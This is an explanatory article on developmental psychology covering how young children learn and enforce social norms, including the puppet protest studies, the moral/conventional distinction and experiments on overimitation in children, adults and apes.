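# How Children Learn Social Norms from Imitation and Enforcement, and How Language Models Learn Them from Text

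## Social norms and how psychologists test whether a child has learned one

Social norms are a group's mostly unwritten rules about right and wrong behaviour, such as how to queue, how loudly to talk, and what people may do with others' belongings. All known cultures have them. Children start to learn them in the first years of life, partly by copying other people and partly from their corrections. Psychologists study this learning largely with small games they invent.

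Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, used one of these games to test whether three-year-olds understand that an activity has a right and a wrong way. A child and an adult have a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end. The adult fits two pieces of wood together into a bat, uses it to push a building block across the board into the gutter, and calls this "daxing". The adult also lifts one side of the board so that the block slides down by itself, but treats that as a mistake. After the child has a turn, a hand puppet called Max comes back, announces that he is going to dax, and lifts the board. Three-year-olds often object, saying things like "No! It does not go like this!" The block ends up in the gutter either way and Max has taken nothing from the child, so she is defending a way of doing things that she learned a few minutes earlier.

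### Habits, conventions and norms

A regularity is something people in a group usually do, whether or not anyone minds when somebody doesn't. *Children’s Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) gives the example of going to the bakery on Saturday mornings. Staying in bed instead would be unusual but not wrong.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that could have been different and that people follow because others do. Driving on one side of the road is the standard example. Two oncoming drivers can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they risk a collision if they choose differently, so once everyone keeps to one side, no driver gains by switching alone. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions this way in 1969, as stable solutions to coordination problems. Morning tooth brushing, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's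 *Social Norms* (2011), is not a convention in this sense, since nearly everyone does it but hardly anyone does it because others do.

A social norm is a standard of behaviour that a group shares and enforces, so departing from it counts as wrong, not merely unusual. A rule can be both a convention and a norm. Most drivers would keep to the usual side of the road out of self-interest alone, but people also condemn those who don't, and the law punishes them. Some conventions of dress are not norms.

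A norm can also exist where hardly anyone follows it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik, a people of Uganda, avoided receiving gifts and hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. They evidently thought the rule bound them, since they went to such lengths to avoid it, but an observer who only counted acts of sharing might have concluded that they had no such rule. Small children can also accept a sharing norm without following it. Paulus and Schmidt's *The early development of the normative mind* cites a 2013 study of sharing by Smith, Blake and Harris, whose title begins "I should but I won't", among the evidence that children grasp fairness early.

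Norms need enforcement more than conventions do because following them often goes against a person's own interest. The textbook model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player's best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and finally cooperating while the other defects. So each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a norm of cooperation changes this ranking for people who have the right expectations. They rank mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, and defecting against a cooperator third. They then do better by cooperating if they expect the other player to cooperate.

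In Bicchieri's account, such a person must believe that enough others follow the norm and that enough others expect her to follow it. Psychologists similarly distinguish "descriptive" norms, which concern what people do, from "injunctive" norms, which concern what people approve of. The two can differ, as Bicchieri and Xiao showed in 2009 with adults playing a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money. Some players learned what most earlier players had given, some learned what most had said one ought to give, and some learned both. Both kinds of information influenced the players unless the two conflicted, in which case only information about what others had done made a difference.

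Schmidt and Rakoczy compare a descriptive expectation to a weather forecast. A forecast of rain is wrong if the day turns out dry, but the expectation that people should wait their turn still holds when someone jumps the queue, and the queue-jumper is at fault. Preschoolers do not always distinguish what is unlikely or impossible from what is wrong. In work by Shtulman and Phillips that Paulus and Schmidt summarise, they judged immoral acts to be impossible and physically unlikely events to be immoral. When a small child says "you can't do that", an experimenter therefore cannot tell from the words alone whether the child means that the act is wrong or that it is impossible.

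A sanction is any expression of approval or disapproval, from a frown or a correction to a punishment. This breadth matters because open punishment is uncommon in ordinary life. When people record how they respond to violations from day to day, they mostly report gossiping about the offender or avoiding him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). Third-party enforcement is the correction or punishment of a violation by someone whom the violation did not affect, such as the child who corrects Max. Not every theorist includes enforcement in the definition of a norm; for Bicchieri, the expectation that others will punish is optional. Enforcement is useful in research on children because an experimenter can film a correction, unlike an expectation.

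### Rules that bind everyone

Rakoczy and Schmidt, in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, describe norms as "agent-neutral". A child who understands a norm this way takes it to apply to everyone, not only herself. If a girl simply likes pushing the block with the bat, that gives her a reason to push it but no grounds to object when Max prefers to do something else. But if pushing is how one daxes, Max has the same reason to push as she does, and she has grounds to correct him when he doesn't.

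"Everyone" here means everyone in the relevant circumstances. Football's rule against handling the ball, for example, applies to footballers other than goalkeepers, but not to handball players or people carrying a ball home. A norm's scope is the set of people, places and occasions to which it is taken to apply. A child learning a new rule has to learn its scope, as well as the fact that it applies to others and not only to her.

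### Moral and conventional rules

Some rules seem to apply everywhere. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel set out to show that young children already treat a rule against hitting differently from a rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had earlier held that young children know only one kind of rule, the kind adults impose.

*The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Turiel's interview method in detail. The interviewer tells a child a short story about a familiar misdeed, such as one child pushing another off a swing, and asks whether it was wrong and why. The interviewer also asks, in words that suit the child's age, whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country or at another time. If the child says that pushing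 is wrong whatever the principal thinks, and wrong elsewhere too, Turiel counts this as a moral judgement, and the child will usually explain it by the harm to the victim. When asked about chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name, children typically say that the principal may change the rule and other schools may have different ones, and that the act is wrong because people expect otherwise or because the teacher said so.

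Most children show this difference by their fourth birthday, and many show it earlier. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), for example, report in *Moral Development* that three- and four-year-olds typically call hitting wrong even when adults have permitted it. There is also some evidence from children's behaviour. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* followed children from two and a half to three and a half and found that protest against moral violations was stable over the year, while protest against conventional violations was not.

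It is less certain what the answers reveal about morality in general. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that Turiel's definition of morality, with its focus on harm, justice and rights, does not fit cultures that treat a much wider range of offences as moral. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* goes further and allows that a distinctively moral psychology may be largely a product of Western history. The interview results can stand even if that is right, because they show only that children sort the clear cases Turiel chose, not that people everywhere sort every rule into the same two categories.

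Daxing's rules are conventional and also constitutive, meaning that they make the activity what it is, as the rules of chess do. A piece of wood is a queen only because the players treat it as one. Table manners are conventions too, but they regulate something people would do anyway. Schmidt and Rakoczy point out in *Developing an understanding of normativity* that without table manners, people might simply eat with their hands.

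*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, and that studies of them provide only limited evidence about how children come to understand norms. This argument has some merit. A player who lifts the board could be described as having stopped daxing rather than as daxing badly, and a child who objects might be correcting the puppet's use of a word. But Max, the puppet, has announced that he is joining the game, and children tell him how it goes as well as what it is called. An invented game also has an advantage over table manners, because the child cannot have learned its rules at home.

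### From marbles to puppets

Piaget had also used games. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he watched children play marbles to see whether they kept to the rules, and interviewed them about what the rules were and where they came from. But watching a child can only show that her moves fit a rule, not why they fit. A toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward may have no idea that chess exists. Interviewers in Piaget's tradition ask difficult questions, such as whether cows could have been called horses. A young child may fail because she cannot imagine a different history, even though she knows how people use the word. Turiel's questions are easier, but children still need a good deal of language to answer them, and they have to judge a story. A child can also know that adults call something "not okay" without feeling that the rule has any force.

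Researchers can avoid much of this by watching whether a child objects, without being asked for her opinion, when someone makes a mistake that doesn't affect her. If she does, she has applied to another person a standard that she learned for her own behavior. Two-year-olds can take part in these studies, but with infants, researchers have to rely on where and how long a baby looks. Schmidt and Rakoczy argue that researchers cannot tell from looking alone whether a baby thinks "people will do this" or "people should do this".

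Many later studies use the same three phases as the daxing game. An adult demonstrates an action, the child has a turn, and then a newcomer, usually a puppet, leaves out or changes a step.

The demonstration determines what information the child has, but doesn't measure anything about her. Experimenters can vary it, for instance by naming the action or leaving it unnamed, and see how her later behavior changes. The child's own turn shows what she has picked up, including any useless steps she copies (overimitation). If she performs the action, experimenters know that she can, which makes her silence later on a little easier to interpret. Her turn cannot show whether she is doing what she saw or doing what she thinks one must do.

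Rakoczy and colleagues tested this in the last phase by coding the children's reactions to Max from video. They counted "It does not go like this!" as normative protest, an objection that appeals to how something must be done. They counted "Take the stick!" as imperative protest, which is more ambiguous because a child might say it only because they want to see the stick again.

Researchers therefore need a control condition in which Max does exactly the same thing but it is not a mistake. If children object just as often there, they are objecting to something other than a broken rule, such as the lifted board or the puppet itself. In the control condition of the daxing study, the adult showed both actions as equally good options and named neither, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. If children protest more when lifting the board is a mistake, that is evidence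 that they are responding to the mistake, even if the protests themselves are ambiguous.

The children in this first control never learned a rule, so the two conditions differ in more than whether Max broke one. Rakoczy and colleagues fixed this in a second study by teaching the same game in both conditions, this time a game with building blocks and a wall with holes in it. Max said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build, and then built with the blocks in the ordinary way. Building was a mistake only if he had said he would dax. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, varied the location instead, so that an ordinary use of an object was a mistake at the spot where the game was played but acceptable at another.

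Controls cannot show why a child says nothing. She may have missed the mistake, not cared about it, or been too shy to speak. Before the daxing games, Rakoczy and colleagues gave every child three warm-up tasks in which Max made practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool he needed. Children who intervened more often in these tasks also protested more often in the games (a correlation of 0.46, or 0.32 after controlling for age), so some of the silent children had probably noticed Max's mistake but were reluctant to correct him.

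## Overimitation: copying actions that serve no visible purpose

In the daxing game, an adult shows the child that an activity has a name and a right way to do it. Young children also copy pointless steps when nobody has mentioned a game and they only have to get a sticker out of a box. An adult might poke a stick into a hole in the top of a transparent box, where it hits a barrier, and then open a door at the front and take the sticker out. Most four-year-olds who watch this will also poke the stick into the hole, although they can see the barrier.

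*'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines overimitation as copying actions that an observer could see as unnecessary for the goal of the sequence.

### What does not count

A child who ignores the top hole and goes straight to the door is emulating, which means reaching the same outcome as someone else without copying their method. She has still learned from the adult that the box holds a sticker and that the sticker comes out at the front.

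Copying everything is also unremarkable when the mechanism is hidden. If the box is opaque, the poke at the top might release a catch. People likewise hold down two buttons to restart a phone without knowing why it works. Hoehl and colleagues therefore exclude such cases, though they admit that the boundary is not sharp. A child who has used a remote control might suppose that removing a bolt from the outside of a clear box does something to the inside, so she may not conclude that a step is useless even when the walls are transparent.

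Whether infants copy an odd action depends on why the adult seems to have done it. In an experiment that Gergely, Bekkering and Király published in 2002, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light with her head. Her hands were free in front of some infants and busy holding something in front of others, and the infants who saw her with busy hands tended not to copy the head movement. This is known as "rational imitation", on the view that the adult used her head because her hands were busy, so an infant whose own hands are free has no reason to do the same. That explanation is missing when the adult's hands are free.

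Copying someone who turns on a light with their head differs from overimitation because the action, though strange, does turn on the light, while the extra step in overimitation contributes nothing. The two behaviors may still be related, since Yu and Kushnir found in 2016 that children who do more of one also tend to do more of the other.

### Chimpanzees, children and two boxes

Horner and Whiten started this line of research with an experiment reported in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (2005). They tested 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at two Scottish nurseries.

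They used two boxes, one clear and one opaque, that were otherwise identical. Each had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and a hole at the front, covered by a small door. The reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a cartoon sticker for the children, lay in a tube behind the door. The demonstrator tapped the bolt, pushed or dragged it out of the way and poked a tool into the top hole, where it hit a barrier that kept it from touching the tube. Then she took the only two necessary steps, opening the door and using the tool to pull out the reward.

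Each chimpanzee or child watched three demonstrations before a first turn and one more before each of two further turns. They then went through the same procedure with the other box. Half of each species began with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Horner and Whiten measured what percentage of each participant's tool insertions went into the useless top hole. According to Hoehl and colleagues, an exact copy of the demonstration would score 75%, because it has three insertions at the top and one at the front. The median scores were:

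| Group | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| 6 chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% (opaque) | 6% (clear) |
| 6 chimpanzees, clear box first | 0% (clear) | 8% (opaque) |
| 8 children, opaque box first | 71% (opaque) | 80% (clear) |
| 8 children, clear box first | 75% (clear) | 80% (opaque) |

The chimpanzees who started with the opaque box often used the top hole, but almost stopped once they could see inside. Those who started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole and continued to do so with the opaque box, perhaps because they had already seen how the box worked. The children kept using the top hole with both boxes, and neither the transparent walls nor the order of the boxes made a significant difference.

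The children also copied how the demonstrator moved the bolt, nearly always pushing it if she had pushed it and dragging it if she had dragged it. Most of the chimpanzees never removed the bolt, having discovered that the tool would fit through a gap behind it. They did tend to copy the demonstrator's way of opening the door, either lifting or sliding it.

Two further tests suggested that the chimpanzees understood enough physics to recognise the useless steps. In one, they chose between two rakes, only one of which could pull in food, and picked the right one in a median of 80% of trials. In the other, a transparent barrier sometimes blocked the food, and they were right in 75%. Guessing would give 50%. Horner and Whiten did not give the children these tests, but relied on earlier research showing that children of this age understand simple causes.

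The children might have copied to please the demonstrator. In a pilot study, children had told her that the game was about copying and were eager to show her how well they could do it. In the main experiment she therefore told each child to do whatever was necessary to get the sticker, explained that she would not be able to see, and left the room. A hidden camera recorded the children copying her anyway. They typically put the bolt and the door back in place before calling her in, which left no visible evidence of their copying. The demonstrator did not leave the chimpanzees alone. If her presence encouraged copying, leaving only the children alone should have made the difference between the species smaller.

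The groups were small, but other researchers found a similar contrast with a different task. In *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) reported that chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results of a demonstration, while children often copied the demonstrator's actions.

### From toddlers to adults

With Horner and Whiten's clear box, children copy more of the useless actions as they get older, even as they learn how things work. McGuigan and Whiten found in 2009 that 23-month-olds copied almost none of them. Hoehl and colleagues describe a steep rise of about 45% between that age and the preschool years, then smaller increases from three to six. Adults copy nearly everything, and McGuigan, Makinson and Whiten found in 2011 that they reproduced the useless actions more faithfully than preschoolers did.

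The increase also appears with other unfamiliar objects and with gestures, but not in every task. When Freier, Cooper and Mareschal added irrelevant steps to familiar activities such as making a sandwich, five-year-olds copied fewer of them than three-year-olds. They suggested that the younger children had trouble keeping track of how each step related to the overall goal. If so, the three-year-olds were making a planning mistake rather than deliberately copying useless steps.

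Infants' selective imitation develops differently. Gellén and Buttelmann gave the same task to children of 14, 18, 24 and 36 months. The youngest copied an unusual action when the adult had freely chosen it but not when circumstances had forced her to use it. This selectivity disappeared during the second year. So around their second birthday, children seem to copy an unusual action whatever the reason for it, yet they still leave out steps that do nothing in the clear-box task. This is a good reason not to treat the head-touch result as an early form of overimitation.

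The adults' copying is harder to explain, since they presumably know that hitting a barrier with a stick won't release anything. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, tested whether it depends on the social situation. The demonstration included five useless actions: removing two bolts and striking the barrier three times. Adults who had watched two people perform all five copied about four if at least one of those people stayed in the room. If both left, the average was 2.8, though the difference was not statistically significant. Adults who had seen one person include the useless actions and another leave them out copied only about one. But when three demonstrations included the useless actions and only one left them out, the average was 2.8.

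McGuigan and colleagues then pretended that the experiment was over. They pointed to a second box and asked the participants from the three-to-one conditions to check whether it contained a reward for the next person. These adults performed almost no useless actions, averaging 0.5 in one group and 0.1 in the other. McGuigan and colleagues concluded that the adults had understood the box and had been conforming to the majority. The drop doesn't settle the question, because the adults had already opened one box themselves and had seen somebody open it the short way, and because checking for a reward is a different request from taking one's turn.

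Similar tests with children gave conflicting results. In a 2007 study by Lyons and colleagues, three- to five-year-olds went on copying after the experiment had apparently ended, even when they were short of time. McGuigan and Robertson (2015) found that children of about the same age switched to the efficient method.

### Visitors who did not know they were in an experiment

A better test keeps people from thinking they are in an experiment. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put the clear box among the games and puzzles in a public area of Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter dressed as an ordinary visitor waited until someone was using the neighbouring exhibit. She removed the bolt, poked the probe into the top hole several times, opened the front door and pulled out a laminated note. She laughed as she read it, put everything back and wandered off.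 She did not speak to the other visitor or offer them a turn.

The study included 221 visitors: 93 adults, 64 children aged four to nine and 64 aged 10 to 15. Of the 100 who had seen the demonstration, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence, compared with only 18 of the 121 who had not seen it. Among the 84 copiers, 78 also removed the bolt the way they had seen, by pushing or dragging it. Afterwards, everyone said they had not realised they were in an experiment and had taken the woman for another visitor.

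These people cannot have been trying to please an experimenter, because they did not know that there was one. They also weren't responding to a teacher's cues or to the expectations of someone who had just handed them a box. The zoo study therefore shows that people copy useless actions even without these pressures. Hoehl and colleagues suspect that such pressures do raise the rates in laboratories, where children may assume that an adult who does something so plainly useless wants them to notice it.

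The visitors may still have thought this was how they were supposed to operate the exhibit. Whiten and colleagues consider this unlikely, since each visitor saw one stranger do it once and nothing marked the method as customary. They think the visitors assumed the actions might be useful and copied them for that reason. Their data cannot settle this, because they did not ask visitors why they had copied the actions or observe how visitors reacted when someone else left the steps out.

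The experimenters also did not assign visitors to the two groups entirely at random. Anyone who reached the box before the demonstration could begin went into the comparison group, which may therefore have included more people who like to work things out for themselves. This could explain a little of the gap between 84% and 15%, but hardly most of it.

Whiten and colleagues found no difference between the age groups, which seems to conflict with the rise in overimitation from childhood to adulthood in laboratory studies. But they scored each visitor only from zero to two, and the median was two at every age, so they could hardly have detected more exact copying by adults. They also included no children under four, the ages at which the laboratory studies found the steepest rise.

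### Bonobos and orangutans

The chimpanzees in Horner and Whiten's study already knew how to use sticks. In *Is Overimitation a Uniquely Human Phenomenon?*, Clay and Tennie (2018) point out that the chimpanzees could therefore have learned only where to put the stick, not how to move it. The same might be true of the children. Clay and Tennie wanted a test in which the useless action was only a hand movement, with no tool and no effect on the box.

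Researchers tested 46 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 72 children aged three to five at a science museum in Birmingham. An adult made two gestures before opening a wooden box and handing over the reward inside. In one version, she rubbed the lid with the back of her hand and then rotated her wrist in the air. In the other, she traced a cross on the lid and then ran her finger around the groove where the two halves met. After three demonstrations, the child or bonobo received an identical-looking box that could not be opened, so that their usual methods would fail and they would have a reason to try the gestures.

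Of the 53 children who saw the gestures, 42 copied at least one and 15 copied both. None of the 19 children in a control group, who saw the box opened without gestures, made these movements. None of the bonobos copied anything. They pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box, and ten of them gave it back to the experimenter, as if asking for help.

The bonobos were clearly trying, so lack of interest does not explain the result. They might have been less inclined to copy a human than another bonobo, but Clay and Tennie cite two earlier studies in which chimpanzees failed to copy new actions even from other chimpanzees. Clay and Tennie leave open whether the bonobos were unable or unwilling to copy the gestures. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees used the top hole when it might have been useful and stopped when they could see that it wasn't. The bonobos never showed that they could copy such gestures,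 so their result is weaker evidence that they left the gestures out because they recognised them as useless.

There is less evidence on orangutans. Nielsen and Susianto reported in 2010 that they had found no overimitation in captive orangutans. In 1995, Call and Tomasello gave orangutans an opaque box that they could open only by copying the movements of a lever, and they failed to open it. Horner and Whiten suspect that the movements were too small or too alike for an ape to tell apart. Some apes trained or raised by people do copy human actions. The safest conclusion is that apes without this experience rarely copy useless actions, while children do so readily.

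### The dispute over "over"

Lyons, Young and Keil introduced the word "overimitation" in 2007, and some researchers have since objected to it. Amy Gardiner argued that it suggests children do more than the adult did, when in fact they copy very exactly. She preferred "indiscriminate imitation", and Whiten has used "blanket copying". Neither fits much better, because children are not indiscriminate. Gardiner, Greif and Bjorklund found in 2011 that children are less likely to copy a useless action if the adult says "whoops" while doing it.

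A step is superfluous only in relation to a goal, and in these experiments the researcher decides what the goal is. If the goal is to get the sticker, poking the stick into the top hole is a waste of effort. Clay used this standard when she told Science News, in *When kids imitate others, they're just being human*, that the bonobos did "the rational thing to do" by ignoring the gestures and that the children's behavior was irrational. But a child may want to do what the adult did, or to do it properly, and she needs to copy the gestures to do that.

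Hoehl and colleagues keep the word "overimitation" mainly because so many studies already use it. They say it means only that someone copies more than is necessary for an assumed goal, such as getting a reward out of a box, and not that the behaviour is foolish or harmful. The definition works as long as readers remember that the goal is assumed. If the only goal of daxing were to get the block into the gutter, using the bat would count as overimitation too, because lifting the board also gets the block there.

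## Why children copy unnecessary actions

A child who pokes a stick into the top of a clear box may believe that the poke helps to release the sticker. She may know that it does nothing, but copy it to be like the adult who showed her. Or she may think that poking the top is part of how one plays with this box, as using the bat is part of daxing. She does the same thing in all three cases, so psychologists have had to look for situations in which children would act differently depending on their reason for copying.

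### Three explanations

Lyons, Young and Keil think children copy unnecessary actions because they mistakenly believe the actions are needed. Children grow up among tools whose workings they cannot see, and an adult's deliberate handling of a tool is usually a good guide to what makes it work. Lyons and colleagues propose that children rely on this guide automatically, so when an adult purposefully does something to an unfamiliar object, they believe every step is necessary, even one they could see is useless. A child who wants the sticker will therefore perform the useless step too.

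Psychologists including Harriet Over, Malinda Carpenter and Mark Nielsen emphasize affiliation, the wish to form or keep a bond with someone. Children want to belong to the groups around them, and copying people is one way to get closer to them. A pointless tap on a box takes almost no effort, so children can copy it for social reasons even when they know it has no effect.

The normative explanation, which Ben Kenward and Stefanie Keupp, Hannes Rakoczy and their colleagues defend, starts from the fact that many activities include steps with no physical purpose. A footballer could carry the ball into the goal more easily than kick it there, but that would not be football. Children know that such activities exist. If they take the tap to be part of one, they will think that they and anyone else who joins in have to do it. A child who copies for this reason has learned a norm, or what she takes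 for one. If Lyons and colleagues are right, she has instead formed a false belief about how the box works.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, point out that in both the causal and normative explanations, the child sees the tap and the opening of the door as parts of one larger action. The two explanations differ on whether she thinks physics or convention connects the parts. In the affiliation explanation, she sees two separate actions and copies both because the adult did both.

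### Training children to spot silly actions

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tested their explanation that children copy a useless step because they believe it is necessary. They reasoned that children who believe this should keep copying the step even when they are trying not to, whereas copying out of politeness or habit should be fairly easy to stop.

An experimenter first taught 63 children aged three to five to recognise useless actions. He took toy dinosaurs out of eight transparent containers of a familiar kind, nearly always using one useful action and one useless one. For example, he tapped a plastic jar with a feather and then unscrewed the lid. After each container, he asked the child which actions he'd had to do and which had been silly. He praised correct answers lavishly and, for the first six containers, corrected wrong ones by showing,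 for example, that the dinosaur came out just as well without the feather.

The experimenter immediately brought in an unfamiliar object, also largely transparent, with a toy turtle inside. Each child saw two of three such objects: a puzzle box, a cage and a dome. The experimenter again mixed useful actions with useless ones, such as pulling a bolt out of the puzzle box or rotating a basket in the cage. Then he left the room, telling the child, "You can get it out however you want."

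Another 62 children had the same training but never saw the adult open the objects. Only a small minority of them operated the useless mechanisms, so children of this age could work out for themselves how to get the turtle. Lyons and colleagues report that watching the adult multiplied the odds of operating those mechanisms (the chance that a child does it divided by the chance that she doesn't) by 147 for the puzzle box, 22 for the cage and 5 for the dome. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as the rest.

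The children did not copy every detail. For some of them, the experimenter turned the basket by a handle on top, which made the job needlessly hard. Of the children in this group who copied the turning, 78% found an easier grip. They were trying to save effort but still turned the basket, which Lyons and colleagues take as a sign that the children thought the turning itself was necessary.

Children also kept copying after the experiment seemed to be over. The experimenter gave each child a prize, then said he was in a rush and asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Children operated the useless mechanisms on the cage and the dome about as often as before. They operated the one on the puzzle box less often, but still four times as often as children who had never seen the adult open it.

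Lyons and colleagues then trained 29 new children and warned them about the extra steps. The experimenter reminded them of the feather, said he might do something "silly and extra" again, and told them to do only what they had to. They copied him about as often as the children he had not warned. In 2011 Lyons and colleagues reported that children kept copying in a competition, even though the extra steps wasted time and could make them lose.

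Children did copy less when the adult performed the useless action on a physically separate part of the object. The same 29 children saw an object called the Igloo, which came in two halves. The adult did something useless to one half and something useful to the other. A connector joined the halves for some children, and a gap separated them for the others. Even young infants show surprise when one object seems to move another without touching it, so Lyons and colleagues expected that the gap would keep children from seeing the useless action as a cause. The odds of copying were about five times as high with the connector. Without it, children did not perform the useless action significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

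These experiments make simple politeness an unlikely explanation, since the adult had praised the children for calling such actions silly. They are weaker evidence against the normative account, because a child who thinks that turning the basket is part of the game has no reason to call it "silly and extra", so the warning would not stop her. Some of the evidence that copying did not decrease also comes from small groups in which the tests found no significant difference. The test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.10 for the warning with the puzzle box and 0.07 for the dome after the pretended ending, so copying may have decreased in both cases.

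### What children already know

Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked five-year-olds which actions were necessary. Most did not name the useless action, although most did name an equivalent action that was necessary. They could usually explain the purpose of the necessary action but were unsure about the useless one. Four-year-olds in the same research usually left out the useless action if an adult had already performed it. This is evidence against a blind habit of copying, because the children kept track of whether somebody had done the step. They may still have believed the step was necessary, since a child who believed that would also have no reason to repeat it.

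Lyons and colleagues describe the causal belief as implicit, so they could reply that children act on it without being able to report it. That reply is harder to defend when children have just seen a shorter method work. Speidel, Zimmermann, Green and colleagues (2021) showed preschoolers a video of an efficient two-step way to open a puzzle box, and the children used it. The children then watched a four-step version with two irrelevant actions. On their next turn with the same box, they added the irrelevant actions, and the older children added more than the younger ones.

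Older children sometimes copy actions they consider silly. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014) describes a test that gave five- to eight-year-olds familiar objects, so that they would not have to figure out how the objects worked. Even so, 62% of the children copied a useless action at least once, and copying increased with age. Children who had copied a useless action later rated it as more irrational than did children who had left it out. If they had copied it because they mistakenly thought it was necessary, they would have rated it as less irrational.

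Causal reasoning may still play a part with unfamiliar objects. According to *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021), children copy more when the demonstrator uses the same tool for the useless and the useful action, and also after earlier failure. A child who sees a stick do something at one end of a box may well think it is doing something at the other end too, and a child who has failed has reason to doubt that she understands the box. Many of the classic experiments, including Horner and Whiten's, used one tool for both kinds of action.

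### Copying to belong

Nielsen found in 2006 that children imitated a demonstrator more when she responded to them socially. In 2009, Over and Carpenter found that children who had watched a video of a group shutting out one of its members copied an adult more closely than children who had watched a neutral video. Nielsen and Blank tested social influence more directly in 2011. Children watched one adult include a useless step and another adult leave it out. They later included the step when the adult who had used it was present and left it out when the other adult was. They had seen that the step was unnecessary, so the difference must have come from which adult was present.

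But children also copy when there is nobody to please. Children in the experiments by Lyons and colleagues and by Horner and Whiten were alone with the objects, and visitors to Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger who had already left. A desire to resemble people even in their absence could explain this, but it would not explain why children's copying in Nielsen and Blank's study depended on which adult stayed in the room.

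Other children's presence has a different effect. In McGuigan and Robertson's *The influence of peers* (2015), children saw one peer open a box efficiently and another include useless actions. One of the two peers then left the room, and the children mostly used the efficient method regardless of which one stayed. They adopted the useless actions after seeing more peers perform them, then dropped them when they were alone with the box. These children seem to have gone along with a majority in public, as some of McGuigan's adults did.

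A demonstrator's apparent expertise matters to adults as well. In *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition*, Flynn and Smith (2012) found that adults copied useless actions even when they felt less observed, and even when speed earned them money. Fewer than half copied a demonstrator they believed to be another participant. A fellow participant is at least as good to bond with as an experimenter, but probably knows no more about the box than the adult who is watching. The adults may have assumed that the experimenter had a reason for each step.

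The motive to bond may also develop too late to explain the earliest overimitation. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* reports on Concordia University research with infants aged 16 to 21 months. The researchers found little sign that copying useless actions serves social bonding at that age.

### When a puppet takes the short way

The normative explanation, unlike the other two, implies that children who see tapping the box as part of the activity will think a puppet who joins in without tapping is doing it wrong. Kenward tested this in 2012 with 48 three- and five-year-olds, who watched an adult's demonstration alongside a puppet. When the puppet left out the unnecessary action, most of the children protested, some in normative language.

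A child who says "You have to tap it!" while the box is still shut could be giving practical advice. But some children in Kenward's study protested even after the puppet had the prize in hand. By then they had seen that tapping was unnecessary, so a mistaken belief that it was needed to open the box would not explain their protest.

In their 2013 study, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds, and varied how the adult presented the activity. In one game, the useless action was turning a clock hand on a separate box, and the useful one was lifting barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. In the method condition, the adult first showed half of the children how the bell rang, then said she would show them something else, "daxing", and performed both actions. In the goal condition, the other half saw the same two actions without the earlier demonstration,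 and the adult said only that she was going to ring the bells.

Every child copied the useless action in at least one of the three games. The puppet then took two turns, one with the action and one without, and rang the bell both times. Children protested clearly in 29% of the turns when the puppet left the action out, and hardly ever when it included the action. About half of the children protested at least once. In 84% of these protests, they used normative words rather than just demanding the action. They objected modestly more in the method condition than in the goal condition, both over the whole turn and after the bell had rung.

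When an adult asked whether the puppet had done it correctly, five-year-olds in both conditions called skipping the useless action wrong and the full sequence right more often than chance. Three-year-olds did not, perhaps because the question was too hard for them. After seeing the puppet succeed both ways, the children took another turn and copied the useless action somewhat less than before, though all but one still copied it at least once.

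The clock hand was on a separate box, so by the reasoning behind the Igloo experiment, children should have ignored it, but they still copied the action. A belief in some hidden influence across the gap, like those found in magic rituals, could explain this, though Keupp and colleagues find no independent sign that the children held one. It is unclear why the gap stopped the copying in Lyons and colleagues' study but not in this one. Lyons and colleagues had trained the children in their study to call useless actions silly, while Keupp and colleagues presented theirs with games.

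The 2013 conditions differed in both the name of the activity and the earlier demonstration. Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *Over-imitation is not automatic*, therefore gave every child the same demonstration and changed only the request that followed. An adult put two loose puzzle pieces in place, then demonstrated "daxing", which meant performing a useless action, then removing a strip of Velcro and turning over a transparent cup to get another piece. Afterwards she asked the child either to dax or to find a puzzle piece. The 32 children, who were about four and a half years old on average, each received both kinds of request with different tasks. They performed the useless action in 74% of the daxing tasks and 29% of the puzzle-piece tasks. Some of the useless actions in the puzzle-piece tasks may also have been deliberate, since in six of these 17 cases the child explained that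 they had been daxing.

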